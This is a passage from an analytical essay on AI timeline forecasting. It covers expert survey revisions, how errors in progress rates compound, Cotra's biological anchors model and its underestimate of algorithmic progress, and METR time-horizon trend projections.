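The 2023 results also placed simple Python coding in the future, although Codex had been released two years earlier. Some respondents may not have known what existing systems could do, or may have had a stricter standard in mind. The survey method also contributes to the error. Its fitted curves always place an event after the survey, so the dates for tasks that AI can already do are always too late.

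### Are the revisions predictable?

In each new round, the HLMI date moved earlier. This looks suspicious, because calibrated forecasters should not expect their own probabilities to rise or fall on average. Someone who says 30% today but expects to say 40% next year already has reason to say 40%.

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as HLMI by 2047, and not to the median date. If nothing happens, the median date should usually move later, because the forecaster can rule out the years that have passed. Someone who assumed a constant yearly chance and gave 2061 in 2016 would have given about 2070 in December 2024, but the researchers gave 2042. Forecasters who expected HLMI around a particular date would have changed their median less, but they would not have moved it earlier without news about progress.

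A big revision does not prove that the earlier forecast was careless. According to the organisers' later reanalysis, the combined curve in 2022 reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060. A straight line between these points gives HLMI about a 33% chance by 2047. By 2023 this had risen to 50%. If a calibrated forecaster starts at probability *p*, the squared changes in their forecast until the question resolves add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average. Starting from 33%, that total is 0.22, and a jump of 17 percentage points contributes only 0.03. A calibrated forecaster could well make such a jump after seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4.

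The fact that all three revisions went in the same direction is also weak evidence. If each were equally likely to go either way, all three would agree a quarter of the time. The date moved by only two years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and Grace and colleagues found that small changes to their code and data cleaning moved the 2022 survey's date from 2059 to 2060. The other two revisions came within two and a half years and may both reflect the same surge in AI progress.

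Forecasts for other questions in the survey moved in both directions. The date for automating all occupations moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer rounds. In 2023, the forecast for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem, was 27 years away, or about 2050. In December 2024, less than two years before AI solved one, the forecast was about 2054.

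The test also works only if the same forecaster makes every revision. Each round of the survey invites people who published recently, so the group changes. If people who expect rapid progress became more likely to enter the field after ChatGPT, the average forecast date would move earlier even if nobody changed their mind.

The HLMI dates alone therefore do not show that researchers revised predictably. The mathematics forecasts are better evidence, because AI reached those milestones well before even the revised dates. Forecasters who underreact to news keep revising in the same direction, and this may be what happened with mathematics. It will remain unclear whether this also happened with HLMI until HLMI arrives or its predicted dates pass.

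Extending the trend in the revisions does not reliably correct for this, because the result depends heavily on where the trend begins. The forecast horizon reaches zero in early 2027 on a straight line through the 2022 and 2024 dates, but in about 2030 on a line through the 2016 and 2024 dates. Neither line measures how fast AI is improving, because both are based on changes in opinion.

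## How an error in the rate of progress grows into decades

A forecaster can survey opinions about when a milestone will arrive, or calculate the date from a measure of progress, a goal on that measure and the rate at which AI is approaching it. The 2020 "biological anchors" forecast measured progress in effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. Other forecasters use METR time horizons. Both measures have grown roughly exponentially, so progress is easiest to count in doublings.

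### Wrong rates and wrong distances

Suppose a goal is *D* doublings away and a forecaster assumes *g′* doublings a year. The predicted wait is *D*/*g′*. If progress really runs at *g* doublings a year, the actual wait is *D*/*g*, and the relative error is

(*D*/*g′* − *D*/*g*) ÷ (*D*/*g′*) = 1 − *g′*/*g*

The distance cancels out. If progress runs twice as fast as the forecaster assumed, the relative error is 50% at any distance.

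If the rate is right but the goal is three doublings further away than the forecaster thought, the event comes 3/*g* years late, no matter how long the predicted wait was. The table shows the effects of errors in rate and in distance for a forecaster who assumes one doubling a year.

| What is really true | Forecast of 2 years | Forecast of 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Progress runs at two doublings a year | 1 year too slow (50%) | 10 years too slow (50%) |
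| Progress runs at half a doubling a year | 2 years too fast (−100%) | 20 years too fast (−100%) |
| The goal is three doublings further away | 3 years too fast (−150%) | 3 years too fast (−15%) |

An error in the assumed rate of progress shifts a forecast by more years the longer the predicted wait. If progress is 25% faster than assumed, the wait is a fifth shorter than predicted, which is three years on a predicted wait of fifteen. If each doubling is assumed to take a year, misjudging the distance to the goal by three doublings also shifts the forecast by three years. Compared with that mistake, the error in the rate is larger on longer waits and smaller on shorter ones.

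An error in the number of doublings needed can also cancel an error in the rate. A forecaster who expects 20 doublings at one a year will predict the right date if the goal is really 30 doublings away and progress runs at 1.5 doublings a year. One accurate date therefore does not show that the forecaster's model was right.

Estimates of the rate of progress have been wrong by about a factor of two. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's revised data, time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. If that faster rate lasted, milestones would arrive in just over half the time forecast at the old rate.

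*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), part of the research behind *AI 2027*, shows how much the rate of progress matters even when the goal is extremely vague. It forecasts when AI will do all the coding at a leading AI company better, faster and more cheaply than the company's best engineer. The best public system at the time had a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. Lifland guessed that the goal required a time horizon of ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, going from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16 doublings, with an interval of about 9 to 23.

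The two forecasters put the doubling time at 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months. If doublings came at a steady pace, the central estimate of the wait would be about six years. Varying only the goal gives waits of 3.5 to 8.7 years, while varying only the doubling time gives 3.4 to 12.2 years. So a 14,000-fold range in the goal moves the date less than a 3.6-fold range in the doubling time.

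### Chance variation around a steady trend

Progress also varies from year to year. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models the cost of a technology as a random walk with a trend. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock. The shocks add up, so one bad year makes the cost higher in every later year than it would otherwise have been.

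A forecaster who uses the last *m* years of data to estimate the average change makes two errors when looking *t* years ahead. The future shocks are unknown, and the estimated average is slightly wrong. If one year's shock has a variance of 1, the variance of the forecast's logarithmic error is

*t* + *t*²/*m*

The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the misjudged rate. Farmer and Lafond also multiply the total by a factor for not knowing the size of the shocks, but this factor is the same at every horizon. The square root of the total is the typical logarithmic error, and dividing it by the yearly trend gives an approximate error in years. In the table, the forecaster has ten years of data, and one unit is the time the trend takes to move as far as one typical shock does.

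| Years ahead | Variance from shocks | Variance from misjudged rate | Typical error (units) | Error per year of wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 7.7 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 40 | 160 | 14.1 | 0.35 |

A twenty-year forecast has about 7.4 times the error in years of a one-year forecast, but less than half the error as a share of the wait. Good and bad years partly offset each other over a long wait, while a single bad year can ruin a one-year forecast. As the wait grows, the share approaches 0.32 rather than zero, because the error from misjudging the rate of progress grows in proportion to the wait. Beyond ten years, the length of the forecaster's data, misjudging the rate causes more of the error than the yearly shocks do.

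For computer memory chips, one unit is about ten months, based on Farmer and Lafond's estimates of the trend and the shocks. A one-year forecast of chip costs would typically be off by nearly a year, and a twenty-year forecast by about six and a half years.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on records for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, beer and many industrial chemicals. For each one they went back to every possible year, estimated the trend from the five previous yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. Errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. Shocks tended to carry over from one year to the next, and the model fitted well once it allowed for this. Errors also shrank by about as much as a steady trend implies when they used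 more past data, up to 16 years.

The test probably makes long-range forecasting look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved over their whole record. They dropped nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, but a forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out. Only nine of the 53 records are long enough to test a forecast 20 years ahead, and nearly half of the forecasts at that distance are for the cost of American milk. They report that giving every technology equal weight does not change the overall result. They also found signs that forecasts more than about 11 years ahead predicted slightly faster progress than occurred.

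Across the 53 technologies, each extra 10 percentage points of yearly improvement went with shocks nearly 8 points larger, so AI's fast progress is no reason to expect it to be steadier. All 53 records measure cost, which is much easier to measure consistently over decades than what an AI system can do.

### When each doubling is faster than the last

Farmer and Lafond's formula assumes a constant average rate of progress, which may not hold for AI because AI systems now do some of the work of improving AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

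If better AI speeds up research, each doubling may take less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes *T* years and each later one takes *s* times as long as the last. The time for *n* doublings is

*T* × (1 − *s*ⁿ) / (1 − *s*)

When *s* is below 1, this total never exceeds *T*/(1 − *s*), however many doublings the goal requires. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

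| Each doubling compared with the last | 2 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | 40 doublings | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter (*s* = 0.90) | 0.95 years | 3.3 years | 4.4 years | 4.9 years | 5 years |
| 5% shorter (*s* = 0.95) | 0.98 years | 4.0 years | 6.4 years | 8.7 years | 10 years |
| The same (*s* = 1.00) | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | None |
| 5% longer (*s* = 1.05) | 1.03 years | 6.3 years | 16.5 years | 60 years | None |

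After two doublings the four cases differ by only about four weeks, and no measure of AI progress is precise enough to tell them apart. The time to reach 40 doublings, however, ranges from 5 years to 60. Which case is true therefore hardly matters for a short-range forecast but matters more than anything else for a long-range one.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave 40% to 45% probability to the case in which each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* points out that this limit doesn't depend on the starting point or the goal. Even if AI started with a time horizon of a nanosecond and needed one of a trillion years, the curve would get there before the end of 2029. The forecasters had attached no uncertainty to the 10%, although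 it was one of the most influential numbers in their model. Lifland later changed this.

Lifland and Jurkovic argued that each doubling of task length would take less time than the last, partly because, for people, moving from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. The critic doubts that this holds for AI, which learns from examples, because far more examples exist of short tasks than of long ones. Neither side had measured how difficulty changes with task length.

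The evidence that automated research would speed itself up is also thin. Chan and colleagues explain that once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if the returns to research effort, *r*, are above 1 and slows if they are below 1. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research, with wide uncertainty. Economists usually define *r* as the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. On that definition, if twice as much AI labour does twice as much research, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. That is 0.89 times as long if *r* is 1.2 and 0.72 times if *r* is 1.9, but 1.08 times if *r* is 0.9.

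Chan and colleagues calculate that at the estimated values the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half after full automation, if nothing else slowed it. The possible obstacles they list are a shortage of computing power for experiments, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that can take three months or more. They judge that productivity gains so far are too small to start such an acceleration, but are probably getting close. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters in a pilot study were more cautious. They gave an 18% chance that AI would make six years' worth of progress in two, even assuming that it could beat human researchers at month-long projects.

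*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the idea of infinite progress by a fixed date to a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years and AI researchers then work twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit within four years. This result is an artefact of the arithmetic, and the doubling times have to stop shrinking at some point.

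Ord argues that whether AI progress could become infinite by a finite date depends on the generation time, the time it takes for one AI system to help build the next. A loop that takes six months and quadruples AI's abilities has a doubling time of three months but a generation time of six. If the gain per loop keeps growing, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays at six months. Progress is then faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite because only finitely many loops fit before any date. It could become infinite only if the generation time also shrank towards zero, which Ord thinks is very unlikely because some steps always take time.

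A minimum doubling time stops progress from becoming infinite at a finite date, but leaves most of the acceleration. If doublings start at six months and shrink by 10% each time until they take one month, 40 of them take about 6.1 years. They would take 4.9 years without the minimum and 20 years at a steady six months each. Ord expects progress to accelerate, then continue at a faster but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. He also concludes that nobody can tell from a finite stretch of data whether a process will explode. A long-range forecaster therefore has to settle this question, the most important one, by argument rather than from the trend so far.

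### When progress slows

A slowdown makes a goal arrive later than forecast, and it also causes larger errors at long range. Suppose progress runs at one doubling a year for two years and then at half that rate. A forecast that assumes the first rate will continue is exactly right for a goal two doublings away, but a goal 20 doublings away takes 38 years instead of the forecast 20.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the best-developed estimate of this kind, for computing power. It assumes that an AI system's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which better algorithms raise. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, which also need computing power. Because ideas get harder to find, algorithms keep improving at a steady rate only if the computing power for experiments keeps growing. In this model, the growth rate of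 time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of computing power, so if one halves, so does the other.

They then applied OpenAI's spending projections, in which its computing power grows more slowly from about 2028. On the old trend, AI would reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2029, but with the slowdown it would take until 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

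The model assumes that computing power alone limits research, so it leaves out the feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe. The main evidence for it is that time horizons and computing power both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, but two quantities can do that without one driving the other. Whitfill and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both, time horizons increased with computing power at a similar rate, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. If that levelling off is real, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven. With human researchers added to the model, halving the growth of computing power cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

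Limits on money and methods could also slow progress. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, allows for limits on investment, chip production, energy and recruitment. Chan and colleagues note that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support the current pace after 2028. Developers have partly replaced this text with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from those that succeed. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, but may not carry over to fields such as biology, where feedback is slower and costs more. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power and developers can no longer expand it so quickly.

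A forecaster who allows for both acceleration and slowdown has to choose how strong each will be, and that choice can change the forecast more than new data does. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, its median date for the full automation of coding moved three to five years later. Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated, and the group says new evidence had a smaller effect.

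Three months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. By the simple formula, this shortens any wait by 27%, which accounts for about one year of the change.

### Measuring the rate

All these calculations start from a measured rate of progress, but Sarma and colleagues report that leading AI benchmarks often stop separating the best systems within two years of release. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, if the size of the shocks is known, having two years of data instead of ten raises the typical error of a one-year forecast by 17% and nearly doubles that of a twenty-year forecast.

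METR's time horizons have the same problem. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says that most of the tasks in its original test took people eight hours or less. METR has since added longer tasks, but Ord notes that the longest take 16 hours and that METR says the test cannot measure time horizons beyond that. A one-month time horizon is more than three doublings past this limit. If AI research started to accelerate, AI systems could pass the limit before the acceleration was clear.

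Forecasters can switch to a new test, but they then need to know how its scale relates to the old one. Costa estimates from seven systems that each doubling on METR's old test corresponds to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one. Detecting a 10% difference between the scales would take about 31 systems. On Costa's estimate, a forecast that uses the rate from the old test and a goal on the new one is too slow by about 17%, or more than three years in twenty. Using the same scale for both avoids this error.

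Costa also compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In raw percentages, each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.3 points on the new one. In log-odds, which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, the gains on the two tests were almost equal. Ord makes a similar point about chess programs, whose progress is roughly linear in Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Steady progress on one scale can be acceleration on another, so the shrink factor in a forecast depends partly on the forecaster's choice of units.

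Costa's main result is that few AI systems have the public data needed to study the link between computing power and ability, which compute-based forecasts rely on. Of the 62 systems in his audit, which runs up to August 2026, only seven have both a public estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Developers rarely disclose the computing power behind closed systems, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) they keep private, and none of the audit's closed systems released in 2026 has an estimate. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, have estimates, but none has a METR time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues had to work out their own time horizons for the Llama and Qwen models, mostly from scores on other benchmarks.

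Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 come from METR's time horizon programme. Because they share tasks and methods, a flaw in the test could bias all 52 in the same direction. Adding more results from the programme would make the trend line look more certain without correcting the estimated rate of progress.

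## The 2020 biological anchors forecast and where its error came from

Analysts can check the inputs of a long-range forecast against measured rates of progress years before the forecast date. The best-known forecast checked this way is the biological anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra built at Open Philanthropy. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) warned that the report might contain errors and asked readers not to share its main graphics on social media.

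The model estimates when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative model". *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI, defines this as a model whose many copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra assumed that computing power was the main obstacle, so the date depends on how much computation training would take and how fast developers gain access to computing power.

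### How much computation training would take

Researchers count computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Nobody knew how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model, so Cotra made six estimates based on the human brain and its evolution, and weighted them.

| Anchor | What training is assumed to take | Median FLOP | Weight |
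|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network that computes as fast as a brain, with feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same speed, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
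| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The horizon is roughly the time a person would need to take in enough data to tell whether a change to the model helped. Predicting the next word gives feedback within about a second. Learning to run a long project might take weeks of experience per lesson, so training would need much more compute. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty.

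### When developers could afford it

Cotra then projected three trends:

- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.
- The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and level off after falling a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

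Combining these with the weighted anchors gave an 8% chance that training would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The range of reasonable inputs was wide. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the chance by 2036 as 18% on Cotra's best guess, 2% on conservative assumptions and 45% on aggressive ones.

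### The revisions of 2022 and 2023

Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), mainly because she lowered her requirement for what AI had to do. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the faster research would soon lead to the remaining abilities. Coding gives quick feedback, so she put more weight on short training horizons. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

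*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) kept the same basic structure but let AI speed up research on hardware and algorithms. Davidson estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times more effective compute than AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. His median time between the two was only three years. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), this feedback moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

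### Assumed and measured growth

Nobody can check the 2050 date yet. Alexander calls it about twenty years too late, but he is comparing it with newer forecasts, most of which range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Epoch AI has measured the actual growth rates, so we can compare the forecast's rates with those. The table takes Epoch AI's figures from Alexander and from Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), an assessment of Davidson's model. Each number is a yearly multiple, so 1.3 means growth of 30% a year.

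| What grows | Cotra's long-run assumption | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4, after a faster rise to 2025 | about 2.5 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 2.5 | 10.7 |

The measured total combines 3.6-fold yearly growth in computation with a 3.0-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Training runs also became longer, which Cotra's model did not include. Crox estimates a slightly higher total of about 12 times a year, compared with 2.5 in Davidson's model.

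Alexander concludes that Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and price but were badly wrong about algorithms, which improved by 200% a year instead of the 30% they forecast. His verdict on spending is fair through 2025, when Cotra expected a rapid rise. But if spending keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, her long-run assumption will turn out much too low.

The date depends on the assumed computation requirement as well as the growth rates. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the forecast date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to late 2034. With the old growth rates, cutting the required computation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP moved it to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028. The lower requirement rests on Crox's judgment that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and he concedes that the true share could be 0.25%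 or 15%.

### Why a study of image classifiers misled

Cotra took the rate of algorithmic progress mainly from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They measured how much computation newer networks needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 that amount had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, which is equivalent to efficiency growing by 68% a year.

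The weakness was the choice of target: AlexNet's accuracy was easy to reach by 2019, and measuring against an easy target misses much of the progress in algorithms. Suppose an old method needs 10 units of computation for an easy score and 100,000 for a hard one, while a new method needs 1 and 100. The new method saves a factor of 10 on the easy score and 1,000 on the hard one. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed that the estimated pace could vary about tenfold with the choice of target. They fitted a model to 124 image classifiers at the scales their developers had used, and found that the required computation halved every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months.

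Estimates for language models were similar. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found a halving time of about 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other estimates, 6 months and 7.5 months.

Cotra also slowed the study's rate. She reasoned that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but could improve a transformative model only indirectly, since nobody had trained one. She also expected that halving the compute needed to train one might require separate advances in areas such as vision, language and motor control. These arguments were sensible, but she should have raised the rate. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other major part of her forecast.

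The measured tripling may not be a steady rate either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains at 2023 scales, measured logarithmically, to the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. At very small scales, all the innovations tested together cut the compute needed by a factor of only about eight. A forecaster who extends the tripling for decades therefore assumes that advances as large as the transformer will keep arriving.

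### One anchor with the measured rates

The medium-horizon anchor had the most weight, so it is the natural one to recompute.

1. The anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³. Effective compute therefore had to grow by a factor of 10¹¹.
2. Cotra's long-run rates multiply to 1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32 = 2.46 a year, or 0.39 factors of ten. The wait is 11 / 0.39, or about 28 years, which gives 2048.
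3. The measured rate of 10.7 a year is 1.03 factors of ten. The wait is 11 / 1.03, or about 10.7 years, which gives 2031.

The 2048 date is close to Cotra's median, although this calculation leaves out the early rise in spending and the limits on each trend. If the measured rates last, the predicted wait would be about 2.6 times as long as the actual one. But those rates may not last, because they imply a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2031, and Crox expects energy supply to become a constraint at about 10²⁹ FLOP.

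To isolate the error about algorithms, suppose that computing power grows at the measured rate until 2025 and at Cotra's slower long-run rate afterwards. Only the assumption about algorithms then changes:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Date for the medium-horizon anchor |
|---|---|
| 1.32 (Cotra's assumption) | 2045 |
| 1.68 (Hernandez and Brown's measurement) | 2040 |
| 3.0 (Epoch AI's measurement) | 2033 |

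The assumption about algorithms alone adds about twelve years to the forecast. Roughly five of those years come from Cotra's decision to slow the measured rate, and seven from the measurement itself. Her nearly tenfold error about what a dollar bought in 2020 accounts for only about two and a half years at her assumed growth rate, because it shifts the starting point and does not compound.

### Were the anchors arbitrary?

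Some critics think the growth rates are a side issue. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) defends AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that averaging guesses does not help when nobody understands what they are guessing about. Its main example is the evolution anchor, for which Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestral creatures were alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. Worms' computation has no obvious bearing on what it takes to train an AI, and the critic sees the anchor's inclusion as a reason to distrust the others. David Roodman, an earlier reviewer, also objected to how the report mixed its anchors, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*.

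Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that using only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result. The calculation above supports him. At Cotra's growth rates, the short-horizon anchor alone gives about 2042 and the long-horizon anchor about 2055, so the choice among the three horizons moves the date by about 13 years, while replacing her growth rates with the measured ones moves the medium-horizon date by 17 years. Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important, because each tenfold increase in the requirement adds 2.6 years at her rates but only about one year at the measured rates.

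But this shows only that the result does not depend on the worms, not that a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days is the right target. If the true requirement lies outside the range of the anchors, averaging them cannot reveal it.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms of the model but values it for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive. Read this way, a date around 2050 is a late limit, and an earlier arrival would not refute it. But a limit that is decades too late is of little use for planning, and many readers took the median as a forecast.

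A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had determined the forecast in advance, and that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander replied that only one usable study of algorithms existed, and that rounding its rate up would still have produced a date much too late. The commenter pointed out that Cotra's 2022 revision shortened the forecast in several ways other than simply raising that rate. The model left room for judgment, but this does not show that Cotra used that room to please anyone.

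### What the model got right

Cotra predicted that AI would advance mainly because developers trained models with far more computation, and the data-centre boom of the following years confirmed this. Effective compute also proved a useful measure of progress. The model's main omission is that AI now improves partly by using more computation when it answers. A defender of Yudkowsky thinks this explains much of the recent speed-up. A commenter replied that the extra computation soon costs more than hiring people, so training still matters most over the long run.

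These successes did not correct the forecast date because the growth rates multiply. An accurate price trend does not offset an error in the rate of algorithmic progress, and that error compounds for as long as the forecast runs. A five-year forecast for 2025 with the right amount of computing power and Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress would have put effective compute about 60 times too low, which is less than two years of progress at the measured pace. Over the full period until the medium-horizon anchor, the same error delays the forecast date by about twelve years.

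Other forecasters with later information made similar mistakes. In a 2022 tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts predicted how fast spending and algorithmic efficiency would grow, with efficiency measured on the same AlexNet test. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put their answers into an Epoch AI model that resembles Cotra's but replaces the biological anchors with trends from existing AI systems. The median date for transformative AI was 2036 with Epoch AI's inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters'. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to grow by only 6% to 11% a year, partly because some thought cost-cutting at companies such as Meta and Google would limit that growth.

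## How a forecast one or two years ahead is made

Cotra had to guess how much computation a transformative model would need, then project three trends over decades. A forecaster looking one or two years ahead can skip the guess and start from what AI systems can already do. The usual method is to pick a measure of ability, fit a trend to its past values and extend it. Forecasters then adjust the result for what they already know about the coming period, such as models in training, chips on order and money committed. METR's time horizons are a good example of such a measure because their trend has shaped many recent forecasts.

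### Estimating a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues collected 170 tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours.

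They estimated each system's time horizon in three steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the average time of the successful attempts became the task's length. This took more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours.
2. The AI system attempted the same tasks.
3. A logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near 0%, related the system's chance of success to the length of the task. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the system's 50% time horizon.

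Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models in early 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes. Time horizons at 80% success were roughly one-fifth as long.

The time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the system works, since AI is usually several times faster than people at tasks it can do. The odds of success are about even across tasks of that length, but not on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

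### Fitting the trend and carrying it forward

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date. The points lay close to a straight line, which means the time horizon doubled at a constant rate, about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. An exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line through the unlogged data or a curve that reaches infinity by a fixed date. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve because growth has not slowed and because small changes in early data can greatly change the predicted ceiling.

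In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger test with 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least eight hours, up from 14. The doubling time depends on where the trend starts and which version of the test measures it:

| Models included | Doubling time, old test | Doubling time, new test |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

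(The new test's figure since 2019 reuses old estimates for models released before 2023.)

A doubling time of 89 days means growth of about 17 times a year, and 131 days means about 7 times. The new test shows faster growth because it lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for recent ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

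METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, added in February 2026, is among the latest within the test's reliable range. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives it as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The table projects that estimate forward using each of the new test's doubling times. For comparison, a working month is about 167 hours.

| Doubling time | February 2027 | February 2028 |
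|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 44 hours | 160 hours |
| 131 days | 83 hours | 570 hours |
| 89 days | 206 hours | 3,500 hours |

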